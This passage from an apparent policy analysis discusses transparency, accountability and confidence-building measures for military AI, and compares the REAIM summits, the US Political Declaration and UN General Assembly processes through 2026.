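In the road map, Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend seven kinds of national action on military AI, including transparency and accountability measures. They argue that transparency builds public trust and international confidence that a state is using AI responsibly. But "transparency" has two meanings, and an army can be transparent in one sense without being transparent in the other.

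Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes internal from external transparency. Internal transparency means that a military's own operators know enough about how a system works. External transparency means openness to outsiders, including other states. A message on the northern navy's control screen that the vessel had detected a small boat would help the controller understand why the vessel turned, but the southern captain would still see only an unexplained turn.

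The internal kind is also difficult, because many AI models are opaque. Engineers sometimes build a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to approximate the opaque one. An officer can read the tree, but it may leave out what drove the decision, and Marijan cites scholars who call the result an "ersatz understanding". She thinks militaries will more readily commit to informing their operators than to letting outsiders evaluate their systems.

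The two kinds are connected, though. After the near collision, a navy would have had to understand the reason for the turn before it could tell its neighbour anything useful, and it would still have had to decide whether to share the explanation.

Accountability could help with that decision. Persi Paoli and colleagues want people to remain responsible for military actions that involve AI. They propose checkpoints before a system enters service, such as legal clearance and safety certification, mainly to prevent unsafe or unlawful use. If a state also published which office grants each approval, much as Puscas suggests for legal reviews, a foreign government would know whom to ask after an accident.

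The road map's first national step is a strategy for AI in security and defence. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence* (October 2026) cover the technical, legal and political considerations. If governments followed the guidelines and published their strategies, outsiders could more easily compare them and notice what a state had left out, but they could not tell from a strategy alone whether an army follows it.

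Investigative reports described AI systems that Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, and some alleged that one of them, Lavender, drew on WhatsApp data. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it had no information that the reports were accurate. In June 2024, the Israel Defense Forces published a note on their use of data technologies, including Lavender. Afina and Grand-Clément observe that nobody can independently verify the competing accounts. Israel has also argued that AI does not select targets without human involvement, but Marijan finds that such assurances did not satisfy people alarmed by the reports.

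Marijan would prefer a reputable third party to audit military AI, but she doubts that states will allow it. She therefore proposes partial openness about the uses that most affect global security, through binding commitments, voluntary measures and exchanges of information.

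## Where the measures could be agreed

Each of the road map's four measures requires agreement between at least two governments. Since 2023 states have discussed military AI mainly in three places: the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the US-led Political Declaration and the UN General Assembly. None of the three has put any of the measures into operation.

| | REAIM summits | Political Declaration | UN General Assembly |
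|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 80 states at the 2026 summit but not Russia, plus companies and researchers | Almost 60 states by the end of 2024 | All 193 members, though the US skipped the 2026 talks |
| What they have agreed | Three outcome documents | Principles for responsible use | Resolutions that set up a report and talks |
| Does it bind anyone? | No | No | No |
| Closest to the four measures | General encouragement of CBMs | A promise to release some information | Talks in which some states proposed CBMs |
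| Could it host them? | Expert exchanges, but without Russia | Unlikely while US work on it is suspended | All four, if rivals attend |

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands started REAIM to widen the debate beyond autonomous weapons and to bring companies and researchers into it. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action at the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. In it, they invited governments to draw up national strategies and principles for military AI.

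South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, after five regional consultations. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which Afina writes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* was meant to identify the principles behind responsible use, such as compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunctions. The Blueprint's supporters also encouraged work on CBMs but did not choose any or decide who would run them. About 60 states endorsed it, again including the United States, but China did not.

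Spain planned the third summit for September 2025 but held it in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 80 states present signed the outcome document, as Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence*. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. The signatories recommended that governments assess the risks in more detail and document decisions, so that investigators can trace who was accountable for the use of an automated weapon. Such records would help a navy explain a near collision to its neighbour, if it chose to share them.

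Support has fallen, but it is less clear why. The third document may have gone further than some governments wanted. The United States had also changed administration since Seoul.

REAIM's advantage is the range of people it attracts. At each of five regional consultations in 2025, UNIDIR ran an exercise in which officials, companies and researchers worked through a fictional scenario, from buying an AI system to responding to an incident. Engineers from different militaries could work through a similar scenario as a first step towards the road map's expert groups. But Afina records that many states preferred UN forums for talks between governments. The organisers have also not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, so a scheme agreed at REAIM for notices or accident reports would leave out one of the states whose neighbours most need them. Kenya will host the next summit in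 Nairobi in April 2027.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023. States that endorse it agree to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, and to have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. They agree to test each system rigorously for its defined uses throughout its life. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off, as the northern controllers needed to do when their vessel turned towards the frigate.

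The commitments on transparency are weaker from a rival's point of view. Endorsing states agree that their defence personnel should be able to understand and audit how developers built a system and what data they used, which Marijan would call internal transparency. To outsiders, states promise only to make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out. Each state decides what is appropriate, and there is no standard form or deadline. The northern navy could endorse the Declaration, test its vessels thoroughly and still tell the southern government almost nothing about them.

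Russia and China never endorsed the Declaration, and the United States has since suspended its work on it, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The other endorsers can still keep their promises. They could also agree on a common format for the information they release, but a government other than the United States would have to organise this.

### From a request for views to talks in Geneva

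The Netherlands and South Korea, the main sponsors of REAIM, also took the subject to the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted their first resolution on military AI, 79/239, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on uses of military AI other than autonomous weapons.

He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that 73 states had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. They suggest that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI, which would make detailed CBMs hard to negotiate soon.

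In his June 2025 report, Guterres listed transparency and CBMs among eleven priorities that states had identified for future talks. He encouraged states to consider such measures regionally and subregionally, and recommended steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI at the UN.

The road map came out the following month with similar advice. Any delegation can find it among the UN's documents under resolution 79/239, but that does not mean that states have endorsed it. The road map is also unlikely to be a source of Guterres's recommendations, since he had already published them.

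The second resolution, 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The Assembly agreed to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. The Dutch delegate who introduced the text acknowledged that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national approaches, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript.

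The United States had supported the first resolution but now argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. It seems to object more to the UN's role in AI than to CBMs, because Reaching Critical Will records that a general resolution on regional CBMs passed without a vote in the same session.

Asking for more also reduced support. At the same session, the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those with AI. According to the United Nations record, that text passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom had co-sponsored the resolution on military AI, but they joined Russia and the United States in voting against this one.

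### Three days in June

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges of 15–17 June 2026 as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Participants considered a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and information sharing. They reached no consensus on these measures, though they largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

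Most states wanted a new UN process, and many suggested an open-ended working group, which every member state can join. Several of them wanted the group to focus on specific topics such as CBMs. Irma Arguello, who spoke at the exchanges, listed incident communication as a practical step in her policy brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*.

China had voted for the resolution and supported a new process, although Just Security expects it to be cautious about anything that would limit its military advantages. India wanted people to remain accountable for the use of force and developing countries to have fair access to AI. Russia firmly opposed binding measures but would accept talks that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It called REAIM "destructive", an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.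 The United States did not take part.

On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a third Dutch and South Korean resolution on the subject, with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The dialogue could take up CBMs, but states would still have to agree on specific measures, such as an exercise notice or a place to send accident reports.

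### The road map's case for the UN

Persi Paoli, Grand-Clément and their four colleagues credit the other two venues, REAIM and the Political Declaration, with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons and building the momentum behind resolution 79/239. They object, however, that neither is universal.

Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore recommend a process under UN auspices. States would first agree on core principles and could later develop them into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct or a political declaration. Technical guidance on topics such as testing could supplement the norms. The same process could produce CBMs and help states that lack expertise. Persi Paoli and colleagues say that states could carry out each part separately, so they could announce an exercise, for example, before the principles were finished. They also see the norms as a foundation for future multilateral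 instruments, which leaves room for binding treaties.

The argument for a universal forum is strongest for measures between rivals. If the northern government attends REAIM and the southern one does not, they cannot use that forum to agree on how their navies should behave in the strait. Both belong to the UN, so they could discuss it there. A global process could also give them a standard form for notices, which they could adapt to their own waters.

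The recommendation also suits some of UNIDIR's donors. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolutions and help fund the programme that produced the road map. The advice may still be right, but the speeches in Geneva are better evidence that states want a UN process.

### Would voluntary measures be enough?

Supporters of binding rules can point out that a change of government in Washington was enough to halt work on the Political Declaration. A voluntary promise to announce exercises could end just as easily, while a treaty would at least be harder to abandon. Some states also think the current debate is too favourable to the technology. Mexico, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, objected that talk of making armies more efficient encourages militarisation when states should be preventing conflict.

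The talks on autonomous weapons show how long binding rules can take. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. At its review conference in November 2026, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The delegates committed to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but left open whether the results would be binding. CNA's article of the same title (2026) attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

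Two navies could exchange notices long before 2028, so waiting for a treaty would be a poor reason to delay them. It is harder to answer the worry that governments will adopt a few modest CBMs and then claim to have dealt with the problem. Persi Paoli and colleagues leave open the possibility of a treaty, but they cannot make states pursue one.

### Would a new process help?

States that would rather use existing forums can point to the strain on diplomats. The UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and even large delegations struggle to keep up. Another group would need the same diplomats. At her 2024 workshop, Puscas sensed the same reluctance to create a new forum.

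The existing forums are poorly suited to the subject. The talks on autonomous weapons leave out most of the planning and analysis software that worried Grand-Clément in 2023. Russia has proposed using the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every member state and has experience of drafting recommendations. But any member can block its decisions. In 2026 the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies, so the Commission met only informally, to discuss its working methods.

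Until November, states also had a reason to wait. According to Just Security, many wanted to know what would happen to the autonomous weapons talks before committing to a second process. They now know that diplomatic work on those weapons will continue. That removes one reason for delay, but small delegations will have two subjects to follow.

Opponents of a UN process have a stronger argument about participation. Russia wants all the big powers involved, and for CBMs it has a point, whatever its motives. If the United States sends no notices, other states learn nothing from the scheme about American exercises, however many governments voted for it. The American sovereignty argument applies less easily to voluntary measures, because each state would still decide what to disclose. A government might still fear that others will come to expect a voluntary practice, and Puscas treats that political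 pressure as one of the strengths of CBMs.

Just Security suggests that requiring consensus could make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since either could block an outcome it disliked. That veto would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants a treaty, but it matters much less for CBMs, because a majority cannot make an unwilling navy announce its exercises anyway. The cyber contact directory is a precedent for rivals taking a modest step together.

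A working group without the United States could still be useful to other rivals, and Washington could join later. American officials have not abandoned every channel. UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had contributed funding. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) also mentions a proposal from September for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI safety issues that could threaten national security. If the two governments built this system and it covered military accidents, it would be closer to the road map's reporting mechanism than anything the three venues have produced.

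### The Advisory Board's toolbox

Guterres has also asked his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters to spend 2026 and 2027 on confidence-building measures of all kinds. The Board's members include specialists based in Washington, Moscow and Beijing. The Board can recommend measures but not adopt them.

The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) presents the Board's interim findings. For emerging technologies, the Board suggests voluntary declarations, arrangements for notifying others of incidents, communication channels and common terminology. For military AI, it suggests sharing information, common testing standards, structured dialogues and help for states with less technical capacity. These ideas overlap with three of the road map's four measures, but not with the fourth, advance notice of exercises that use AI.

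The Board has yet to settle whether CBMs for military AI should address accidents, threats to security or both, which actors they should cover, and what they should prevent. It also worries about a two-tier system in which states with less expertise cannot carry out some measures. For example, a small navy could announce an exercise by email but might have no one who could explain why a vessel's software failed.

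The Board's general finding that states tend to stop taking part in stand-alone CBMs supports the road map, since a regular UN process might help keep notices and reports coming. But the Board also found that CBMs weaken when states abandon the agreement they are linked to, so tying exercise notices to a broad deal on military AI could backfire if the deal collapsed.

The Board's views are not fully independent of UNIDIR's. Its members also serve as the institute's trustees, and UNIDIR's director sits on the Board because of his post. Puscas gave the briefing on CBMs for military AI, drawing on her surveys of states and on lessons from cyber, space and biological security. The United Nations report does not mention Grand-Clément or the road map.

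The Board expects CBMs for emerging technologies to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term. It will meet again in January 2027 and complete its final recommendations that June, in time for the General Assembly's autumn session.
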